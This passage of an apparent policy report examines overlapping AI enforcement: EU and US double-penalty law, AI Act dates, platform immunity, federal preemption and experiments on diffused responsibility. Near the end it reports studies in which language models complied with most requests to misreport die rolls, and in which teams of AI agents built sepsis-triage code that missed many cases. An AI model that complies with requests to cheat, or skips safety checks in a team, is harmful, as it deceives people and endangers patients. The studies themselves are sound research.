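If two enforcers find cases separately, the overlap between their cases can help estimate the share of violations each one catches. Suppose a regulator has 30 cases and private plaintiffs, working separately, found 9 of them. If the two sets of findings are statistically independent, the plaintiffs catch about 30% of violations. If the plaintiffs found 28 of the 30, either they catch nearly everything or both enforcers are looking in the same places. Most lawsuits that follow a regulator's press release can't be used for this estimate, so it requires knowing who found the evidence first.

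A second useful time to check whether extra enforcers help is when one arrives or leaves. If one enforcer becomes three and their cases are independent, the total catch rises as long as each catches more than about 37% of what the first caught alone. When one of three independent enforcers leaves, the total catch should fall from 65.7% to 51%. If it does not fall, the departed enforcer was adding nothing. A rise in the others' activity would then suggest that they had been relying on it, while no change would suggest that it had caught only what they also caught.

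Penalties should be counted separately, by money collected and orders obeyed rather than amounts announced. Enforcement layers that all end in a demand for payment share a weakness, whatever their legal basis, because a defendant can ignore every bill. A regime that can cut off a carrier's traffic or withdraw a license still works against such a defendant.

Where no agency has acted, the agencies' own files are probably the best evidence of whether their overlap provides defense in depth or diffuses responsibility. Under defense in depth, the files show referrals that a named office either accepted or declined with a reason. If responsibility is diffused, each agency's file notes that the complaint appeared to belong to another agency.

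## Laws and court rulings that let penalties stack or leave gaps

Enforcers can back one another up only where the law lets more than one of them punish the same conduct. EU law restricts second punishments but allows exceptions. American law largely lets civil enforcers add to one another's penalties, although the Supreme Court has made some of those penalties harder to impose. Both systems also have rules that shield certain actors from most enforcers.

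### When EU law forbids a second penalty

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars trying or punishing someone twice for the same facts, a rule known as ne bis in idem ("not twice for the same"). Its text covers only criminal proceedings, which would exclude almost every fine on a technology company, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads it more broadly. The CJEU's leading ruling on two regulators that fine the same company is *bpost* (2022).

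In 2010 bpost, Belgium's main postal company, changed its discounts in a way that disadvantaged firms that bundle other companies' mail. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million in July 2011 for discriminatory pricing. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million for abusing its market power through the same price system, after taking the earlier fine into account. A Brussels court annulled the postal fine in 2016 because it found no discrimination, and later that year annulled the competition fine because it came from a second case over the same facts. Belgium's highest court overturned the second ruling, and the dispute went to the CJEU.

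Before applying the rule, a court has to decide whether the penalties are criminal in nature. It considers how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and how severe the penalty could be. A fine that national law calls administrative can still count as criminal on the last two grounds alone. In *Sanctions under EU GDPR and recent data regulations*, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, Tielemans expected fines under the newer digital laws to count as criminal, like fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Compensation does not count as a criminal penalty because it repairs a loss.

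One of the two cases must also have ended in a final decision on the merits, whether an acquittal or a conviction. Tielemans points out that many companies could fail to meet this condition, because two parallel investigations may both be unfinished.

The two cases must concern the same facts, not just similar ones, which means the same person and a set of events inseparable in time and space. In competition cases, courts had also required both laws to protect the same legal interest, so a company had no protection against a second case whenever the two regulators enforced laws with different purposes. The CJEU dropped that requirement in *bpost*.

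A second penalty for the same facts is still lawful, as an exception, if the two laws pursue distinct and complementary aims and several further conditions hold. Clear rules must let the company predict both which conduct may bring two penalties and that the authorities will coordinate. The authorities must actually coordinate and bring their cases close together in time. The penalties together must match the seriousness of the offences, so the later authority has to take the earlier fine into account.

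The CJEU left the Belgian courts to apply these conditions, but its remarks favored the competition authority. It thought decisions seventeen months apart were probably close enough in time, and that a larger second fine was not disproportionate in itself. It also acknowledged that nobody can fully judge whether a duplication was necessary until both cases are over. The test is therefore workable for past penalties but gives companies and regulators rather little guidance about future ones.

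The exception is much narrower when two authorities enforce the same rule. The CJEU decided *Nordzucker*, a case about two German sugar producers, on the same day as *bpost*. Germany's competition authority had already fined one of them €195.5 million for a cartel, in a decision that mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria's authority then brought a case over the call. Because both authorities were enforcing the EU's ban on cartels, they could not claim complementary aims. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the CJEU held that Austria could impose a fine only if the German decision had not rested on a finding of anti-competitive purpose or effect in Austria.

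If an incompetent first enforcer brings a weak case and loses, the defendant is therefore protected from any later case with the same aim once the loss is final. The models of independent enforcers leave this out.

### One authority applying another's law

Enforcers can also overlap when one interprets a statute that another enforces. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' data with data from other websites and apps without the users' consent. It treated the breach of privacy law as part of an abuse of market power. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish the abuse.

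The competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the CJEU has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. It may not depart from such a ruling, but may draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it has doubts, or if a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority. The competition authority may continue alone if the data protection authority raises no objection or does not answer within a reasonable time.

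Because of that deadline, a privacy regulator that doesn't respond cannot stall the competition case. But the ruling depends on a general duty of cooperation between public bodies, and de Hert and Hajduk observe that the GDPR itself contains no procedure for working with other kinds of regulator. The newer digital laws have only scattered procedures of this kind.

### What the AI Act provides, and when

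The AI Act does not bar a second fine. Under Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, an authority setting a fine must consider, among other factors, any fines that other AI Act authorities have imposed on the same company for the same infringement. It must also consider fines that other regulators have imposed under other laws for the same activity. The law firm Freshfields notes that member states' penalty systems must also respect ne bis in idem, the principle that no one should be punished twice for the same offence.

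Under *Nordzucker*, if two national authorities fine one company for the same breach of the AI Act, the earlier fine should probably bar the later one, unless each covers effects in its own country. Article 99 instead treats the earlier fine only as a reason to reduce the later one. Its provision on fines under other laws fits *bpost* better, because companies can foresee from it that they may be fined twice, and the later authority must consider the earlier fine.

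Many of the Act's duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The table combines the dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* with summaries from the Portuguese law firm VdA and Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

| Duty | Main addressee | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
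| Original bans, such as emotion recognition at work | Creators and deployers | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | Creators | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Disclosing that content is a deepfake | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Creators | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Creators and deployers | December 2, 2026 |
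| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Creators and deployers | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | Creators and deployers | August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most heavily without banning them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses that the postponement covers, so other laws have to deal with most harm from AI in those fields for another year.

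### Why American law mostly allows stacking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids putting anyone in jeopardy twice for the same offence. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), Alabama convicted Terance Gamble, who had an earlier felony conviction, of possessing a handgun. Federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun, and the federal sentence added nearly three years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the second conviction by seven votes to two, reasoning that an offence is a breach of one government's law and that a state and the federal government are separate sovereigns. If a federal crime covered the New Hampshire robocalls, Steve Kramer's acquittal would not prevent a federal prosecution. The EU rule, by contrast, applies to an acquittal anywhere in the Union.

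*Hudson v. United States* (1997) removed most civil penalties from the reach of the Double Jeopardy Clause. A federal banking regulator had fined three Oklahoma bankers and barred them from the industry, and prosecutors then indicted them over the same loans. The Court allowed the prosecution because the clause forbids only a second criminal punishment. It held that a penalty is civil if Congress meant it to be, unless there is "the clearest proof" that it is criminal in purpose or effect. American courts therefore rarely depart from the legislature's label, whereas the CJEU treats a harsh and punitive fine as criminal whatever its label.

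In the US, a defendant facing a regulator, a state attorney general and a private class action has no general constitutional defense against the combination. The Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines but does not limit the number of enforcers. The Justice Department has a policy against piling on penalties, but defendants cannot enforce it in court.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) also constrains enforcers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had used its own in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for fraud. The Court held by six votes to three that they had a right to a jury, because a fine meant to punish or deter is a remedy that only courts of law could traditionally impose, and because the SEC's case closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit. Under *Hudson* and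 *Jarkesy* together, a fine's punitive purpose entitles the defendant to a jury but does not protect them from being punished again.

After *Jarkesy*, the SEC can still sue for fines in federal court, agencies can still order companies to stop unlawful conduct, and defendants can still settle, as Lingo Telecom did with the FCC. The ruling left open how far it reaches beyond claims that resemble fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, counted more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties and warned that some agencies have no power to seek theirs in court. That would leave a gap in enforcement, because those agencies could no longer fine companies for breaking their rules.

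The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on FCC fines shows the other option, in which an agency issues a fine that binds nobody until the Justice Department wins in court. An American agency that wants to collect a contested punitive fine for something like fraud must therefore expect to prove its case to a jury eventually, either itself or through the Justice Department. This makes cases more expensive and probably reduces their number.

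### A hiring tool that breaks three laws

Suppose an EU employer with a turnover of €1 billion buys a video-interview tool from a vendor with a turnover of €400 million. The software scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces and rejects the low scorers without human review. Applicants with facial paralysis almost always fail.

The employer has probably broken the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions of this importance. Both firms have probably broken the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which the European Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment. The employer has also discriminated against disabled applicants. EU discrimination law requires effective sanctions but leaves their form to the member states. Every member state lets victims seek a remedy, and some, including Spain, also impose administrative fines. The table gives the highest fine under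 each law.

| Law | Employer (deployer) | Vendor (creator) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | €40 million | Usually only for its own duties as a contractor; €20 million if it used the videos unlawfully for its own purposes |
| AI Act, banned practices | €70 million | €35 million |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | None until December 2027, then €30 million | None until December 2027, then €15 million |
| Discrimination law | Compensation, and a fine in some countries | Usually nothing |

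Ne bis in idem protects each company separately, so authorities can fine the employer and the vendor in full for the same interviews. Applicants can receive compensation on top of any fine. The principle is an issue only when more than one fine falls on the same company.

For the employer, the GDPR and AI Act maximums add up to €110 million, but whether authorities may combine the fines depends on how they define their cases. If the privacy authority punishes the employer for keeping the videos too long and the AI authority punishes it for scoring emotions, the facts differ and both fines stand. If both punish it for scoring the same applicants' faces, the facts are probably the same, and the later authority must meet the test in *bpost*. It could argue that the GDPR protects personal data while the AI Act keeps dangerous systems off the market, but it would also have to show that it coordinated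 with the privacy authority. The CJEU does not seem to have ruled on this pair of laws yet.

*bpost* also gives no formula for how much the second authority should reduce its fine to account for the first. If the privacy authority's €5 million fine became final, and the AI authority would have imposed €8 million on its own, the AI authority might add only €3 million, for a total of €8 million. It might instead impose the full €8 million and defend the €13 million total as fitting for two kinds of harm. An €8 million fine that did not mention the earlier one would be the easiest to overturn.

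If the tool scores spoken answers instead of emotions, it is a high-risk system rather than a banned one, and in December 2026 neither company has to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The privacy authority and the rejected applicants can still pursue the employer. Almost nobody can pursue the vendor, although it designed the scoring and may have sold it to a hundred other employers. The creator in the New Hampshire case also faced no penalty.

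In the US, rejected applicants and federal and state enforcers could all bring civil cases over the tool without any double jeopardy problem. Individual statutes set the limits. The federal laws on sex, religious and disability discrimination, for example, cap compensatory and punitive damages at a combined $300,000 per claimant, even against the largest employers. The vendor's liability is less clear. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, to proceed with a claim against the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools, but did not decide whether Workday was liable.

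### Immunity for carrying other people's content

Some gaps are deliberate. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. Most courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a platform keeps this immunity even if it ignores a victim's complaint. The section has exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims. Outside them it blocks both private plaintiffs and state regulators, so adding another state regulator would not close the gap. If Kramer had posted his fake recording on a social network instead of sending it by telephone, the network would almost certainly have been immune from the voters' claims.

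Companies whose AI generates content have a weaker claim to immunity than platforms that only distribute it. Section 230 protects a service only for content that others provide, and a company that is even partly responsible for developing content counts as one of its providers. The company behind a chatbot or image generator can argue that the user's prompt supplied the substance. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section as members of Congress, have said it does not cover generative AI, but courts don't have to follow them. The outcome matters most for a company that runs both the generator and the platform, because it could lose its immunity as creator and keep it as distributor.

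The EU's hosting exemption, now in the Digital Services Act, protects a host from liability for users' illegal content only if the host does not know about the content or removes it promptly after learning of it. A complaint can therefore end a host's exemption in the EU even when it would not affect a platform's immunity in the United States. The exemption covers only liability for users' content, so a platform must still meet its own duties under the Act. The European Commission fined X in 2025 for breaching such duties.

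In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the CJEU limited the exemption further. An unidentified person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The CJEU held that the site's operator and the advertiser were jointly responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in the advertisement, and that the operator could not use the hosting exemption to avoid this.

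Before publishing such an advertisement, the operator must identify any sensitive personal data in it and check that the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish it unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The operator must also try to prevent the advertisement from being copied.

For deepfakes, this moves the distributor's duty from after a complaint to before publication. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends. The CJEU relied on the operator's terms, which gave the operator broad rights to reuse the advertisements for its own purposes. Many social networks have similar terms, but they handle far more posts than a classifieds site, and checking who appears in each one would be expensive and intrusive. If the ruling does cover them, data protection authorities can reach distributors that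 the hosting exemption protects from other enforcers.

### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Preemption, the doctrine that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, could remove whole regimes at once. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade courts, Congress or the states.

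Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled on a challenge to it. The Act required creators and deployers of systems used in decisions such as hiring to take care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The law firm Proskauer thought the department's move was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it. On May 14 the governor signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

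Minnesota banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued days before the ban took effect on August 1, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed. The refusal leaves the ban in force but does not settle whether it is constitutional.

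In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal consumer protection law would override a state law such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, though it may deter states from legislating.

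Only Congress could displace the state laws decisively, and as of late November 2026 it had not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft in June would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would still have let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard. In a question-and-answer document, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's two authors, said this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Such a law would keep the advantage of several enforcers but lose that of several rules, because any loophole in the single standard would limit every enforcer.

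A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes it as a national framework for the most advanced models. It would stop states from putting new duties on creators for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and apply their general laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the prospects of that version.

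A floor would preserve layering best, but someone would have to decide which law protects people more. A state might require faster but less detailed incident reports, for example. Until a court decided that question, creators could dispute which duty applied, and enforcers might hold back.

### A clearinghouse or a lead authority

The *bpost* conditions require authorities to know about one another's cases, yet they often have no regular means of finding out. This is a large problem for AI because so many authorities are involved. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the international law firm CMS, counts more than 2,200 bodies that can interpret and enforce the AI Act, 208 of them concerned with fundamental rights. Most of the others supervise particular kinds of products and will never deal with a hiring tool, for example, so the total overstates how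 many authorities any one company might face.

In January 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, proposed a "Digital Clearinghouse 2.0" where regulators could coordinate. The original was a voluntary network of privacy, competition and consumer regulators that had met seven times by June 2020. The EDPS also wants to remove obstacles to everyday cooperation on cases, and argues that stronger cooperation needs legislation.

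The alternative is to give one authority the lead. Companies would deal with one regulator and one interpretation of the law, and victims would know where to complain. If that authority did nothing, everyone would know whom to blame, which should reduce free-riding. The EU has moved a little in this direction. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, among the July amendments.

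A lead authority's effectiveness depends on its staff and independence, and other authorities cannot make up for its failures if the law shuts them out. Under ne bis in idem, a weak decision by the lead authority could also protect a company from later cases with the same aim. The lead authority would need expertise in several fields. An AI regulator, for example, may be good at testing a hiring tool's accuracy but have little experience proving discrimination.

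A clearinghouse avoids these dangers. It would help most with double coverage, by revealing earlier fines. It would do less about gaps, since sharing information does not oblige any regulator to act.

The better design is probably a clearinghouse that names one authority to answer each complaint and lets the others act if it misses a deadline. The ruling in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* already sets up roughly this arrangement between competition and privacy regulators. To extend it, the EU would need a law that lets authorities share confidential files and sets the deadline in days, since a "reasonable time" allows a slow regulator to delay for a long time.

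## Experiments and statistical studies on shared responsibility and overlapping regulators

Naming one authority to answer each complaint is worthwhile only if people do less when others share a duty, as the free-riding models predict. The best-known evidence that they do is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Each student sat alone in a room, joined a discussion over an intercom, and heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Before the voice cut out, 85% of the students who believed nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

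The victim's chances of receiving help hardly changed, however, because the larger number of bystanders roughly offset each one's lower likelihood of helping. If five independent bystanders each have a 31% chance of going for help, at least one of them will do so 84% of the time. With two bystanders at 62% each, the figure is 86%.

### Who gets the blame for a delegated choice

Later experiments added delegation and punishment. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran seven versions of a game with 920 students in Zurich, in groups of four. One player, the dictator, chooses between a fair and an unfair division of 20 points. The fair division gives everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gives 9 points each to the dictator and a deputy and 1 point each to two receivers. In some versions, the dictator can hand the choice to the deputy, who must then make it. In some versions,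 one receiver, drawn at random, can spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. A point was worth about $2.40 in the versions that students played once.

Where delegation and punishment were both possible, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from dictators who chose the unfair division themselves. When the dictator delegated and the deputy chose the unfair division, receivers took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the deputy. The combined penalty was about 5 points either way, so delegation mainly shifted punishment from the dictator to the deputy.

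The dictators seem to have expected this. Only 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when receivers could. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, versus 4.80 for choosing the fair result and 4.73 for choosing the unfair result directly. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% of choices in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish the dictators more. Dictators kept most of their protection from punishment even in a version where delegating was their only way to reach the unfair result.

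Delegation did not make unfair results more common, at least when receivers could punish. The unfair division occurred in 39% of groups where dictators could delegate and 38% of groups where they could not.

In another version, dictators could hand the choice to a die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair division. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 when the dictator chose the unfair division directly. Using the die cut the penalty by about a third, even though a die cannot be blamed. This may be a rough guide to how people would treat a manager who leaves an unpopular decision to an algorithm.

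Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by measuring each player's responsibility as their share of the total increase in the chance of the unfair result. Suppose receivers expect 20% of dictators to choose unfairly, 50% to delegate, and half of all deputies to choose unfairly. The chance of an unfair result then starts at 45%. Delegating raises it to 50%, and the deputy's unfair choice raises it to 100%. The dictator accounts for 5 of those 55 percentage points, or 9%, and the deputy for the other 91%. This measure explained 42% of the variation in penalties, compared with 29% for a measure of players' intentions and 21% for one based only on the outcome.

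By the same reasoning, a company that releases a general-purpose voice-cloning tool raises the chance of any particular fraud only slightly, and the person who writes the script accounts for nearly all of the remaining increase. Most people would probably blame the user, even if the company was better placed to prevent it.

An intermediary can absorb blame without having much real power. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair divisions. Receivers punished the intermediary more than when the dictator chose directly, and dictators who used an intermediary were punished less and earned more. But in *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott found that when a spokesperson merely announced an unfair division, receivers punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily. They attribute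 this to how the spokespeople delivered the news.

### Harm that any one of several people can cause

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) studied groups in which nobody's choice is likely to matter, whereas in the delegation game one identifiable person always makes the final choice. Participants could accept money and let a laboratory mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A significantly larger share of people agreed to the killing in the groups. A second experiment, set around a charity, gave the same result, and the effect grew when participants repeated it.

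Under the group rule, a refusal saves the mice only if the other seven members refuse too. If each of them has a 30% chance of accepting, all seven refuse only 8% of the time, so a person who refuses gives up the money and probably saves nothing. Participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would matter were a main cause of the difference.

Competing suppliers are in much the same position as Falk's groups. If eight firms could each offer an app that undresses people in photographs, one willing firm is enough to do the harm, so managers at the other seven can tell themselves that refusing changes nothing. A ban that binds all eight removes that excuse. Enforcers instead face the volunteer's dilemma, because one willing regulator is enough to stop the harm.

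### Giving the task to a machine

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarize the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who hires feels less responsible and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

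Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, replaced the hired agent with a machine. In one study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point that they reported, so lying paid. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had to pass the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

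| How participants instructed the program | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Picked a set of example reports for it to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Another 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. The last row overstates the dishonesty a little, since it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported numbers instead. People probably cheated with the dial because it let them profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

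In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask the AI for significantly more of it than the human. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In a variant about tax, where a false report took money from the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across the two studies, although they lost money by refusing.

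Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. A general reminder about fairness reduced it much less, except with GPT-4. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Participants in the die-roll studies could earn at most 60 cents from the rolls.

A dial that sets only an AI agent's goal is a problem for any law that requires proof of intent. The FCC could show that Steve Kramer meant to deceive because he had emailed a script for the fake Biden call. Someone who tells an AI agent only to raise turnout for one side, or to increase profit, leaves no such script. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

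### Teams of AI agents

Responsibility can also diffuse among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between meeting the detection target and staying within budget. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

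Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Anthropic models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement. For three models, the team's safety score was 35 to 59 percentage points below the single agent's, and for the other two it was 1 and 5 points below. The gap was largest for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. A model's behavior on its own, or in a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another task.

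To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, the single agent scored 24 points above the team on average across the models. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. The evidence is weaker than the 84% figure implies, because the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgments, and because in the news task the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

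Remedies that did not work reliably included a group chat, having agents review one another's work, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, did help. On the sepsis task this raised the score by 26 points on average, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Without the specification, the lead worked unevenly on two of the five models.

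The failure of shared personal responsibility is the finding closest to overlapping enforcement, because every agent had the same duty and the same powers. The remedy that worked, appointing a safety lead, supports naming a lead authority. But the safety lead could also rewrite the other agents' work, while a regulator that is first in line to answer a complaint usually cannot change another regulator's decision. Safety also cost money by design, since a program that treated more patients scored worse on the budget.

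### What carries over from the laboratory to firms

Laboratory experiments can show that a mechanism exists, because the researcher changes one thing at a time, but not how strong it is among firms. The participants were mostly anonymous strangers who played for a few dollars and then went home, while firms have lawyers, reputations and business reasons to delegate, such as a contractor's skill. The receivers in Zurich also saw every move, whereas a real enforcer has to find out who decided what.

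Legal rules can also depart from people's instincts about blame. Employers are generally liable for harm that their employees do at work, whoever made the final choice. The EU AI Act likewise treats a company that sells a system under its own name as the provider. Both rules stop firms from shifting blame in the way the Zurich dictators did. In the New Hampshire case, enforcers pursued Kramer, who had delegated the recording, and not the magician who made it. This is the opposite of the Zurich pattern, though the magician said he did not know what the recording was for, while the Zurich deputies knew what they were choosing.

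Most of these experiments also divided responsibility among the people who cause harm. Only the bystander and AI-team experiments divided the duty to prevent harm, which is the duty regulators have. None of the experiments included several enforcers with different legal powers, so evidence on how real regulators behave has to come from records of their work.

### What overlapping agencies cost firms

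*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) measured overlap among US federal agencies using the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. Agencies publish proposed and final rules there, and notices of hearings, enforcement actions and other matters. Software sorted the text into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together.

For each topic and year, the researchers calculated each agency's share of the words, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1. A topic that only one agency writes about scores 0. If one agency writes 75% of the words and another writes 25%, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.375. Nuclear materials and aviation inspection score close to 0.375. Freedom of information, which concerns almost every agency, scores 0.95.

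The same software then measured how much of each company's annual report dealt with each topic. A company's fragmentation score is the average of the topic scores, weighted by those proportions. If 60% of a report concerned a topic scoring 0.9 and 40% a topic scoring 0.7, the company would score 0.82. The average company scores about 0.81. Wells Fargo, a bank, scores 0.87, and HCA, a hospital company, scores 0.73. Financial firms deal with relatively few topics, but many agencies write about each of them.

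The effect sizes in the next table come from a 2022 draft by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, which covers about 60,500 company-years from 1995 to 2019. Each effect size shows what tended to happen in the year after a company's score rose by one standard deviation, or about 0.027. The figures in cents and percentage points come from applying the draft's estimates to a change of that size.

| Outcome in the following year | Associated change |
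|---|---|
| Overhead costs | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation, or about 1 cent per dollar of assets |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation, or about 1 percentage point |
| Sales growth | About 4 percentage points lower |
| Newly listed competitors | 0.67 fewer |
| All listed competitors | 6.1 fewer |

These effects are small compared with the differences among firms, but they are not small in dollar terms. A company with $10 billion in assets would spend about $100 million more on overhead if it followed the average. The fall in the number of competitors is also fairly large, since the median company had 26.

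The estimates compare each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year, after allowing for the total amount of regulation. That rules out many other explanations but does not prove that fragmentation caused the changes. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for a sudden shift in fragmentation large enough to provide a cleaner test but found none.

A rising score also may not mean that more agencies have become active. After the 2016 election, energy conservation and endangered species were among the topics whose fragmentation rose most. The draft links this to cuts at the main agencies responsible, which would mean the score rose because the leading regulator did less. The score is also based on word counts rather than cases or fines, and it leaves out state enforcers and private lawsuits.

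Overlapping regulators can cost firms money. If two agencies ask for the same pollution records, the firm does some of the work twice. If one wants metric units and the other wants imperial, the firm has to keep two sets of records. Conflicts over what the rules require are worse, because the firm may not know which rule to follow or may be unable to obey both.

To separate redundancy from inconsistency, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at topics on which agencies had written documents together, since jointly written rules are unlikely to contradict each other. For companies that dealt mainly with these topics, the estimated loss in return on assets from fragmentation was 47% smaller, the loss in asset growth 34% smaller and the rise in overhead 21% smaller. In the 2025 version, they conclude that inconsistency matters more than redundancy.

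I'd

 be more cautious about that ranking, because nearly four-fifths of the rise in overhead remained even for those companies, and the differences in productivity and sales growth were not statistically significant. An online summary of *Regulatory Fragmentation* also says that merely redundant rules are costly.

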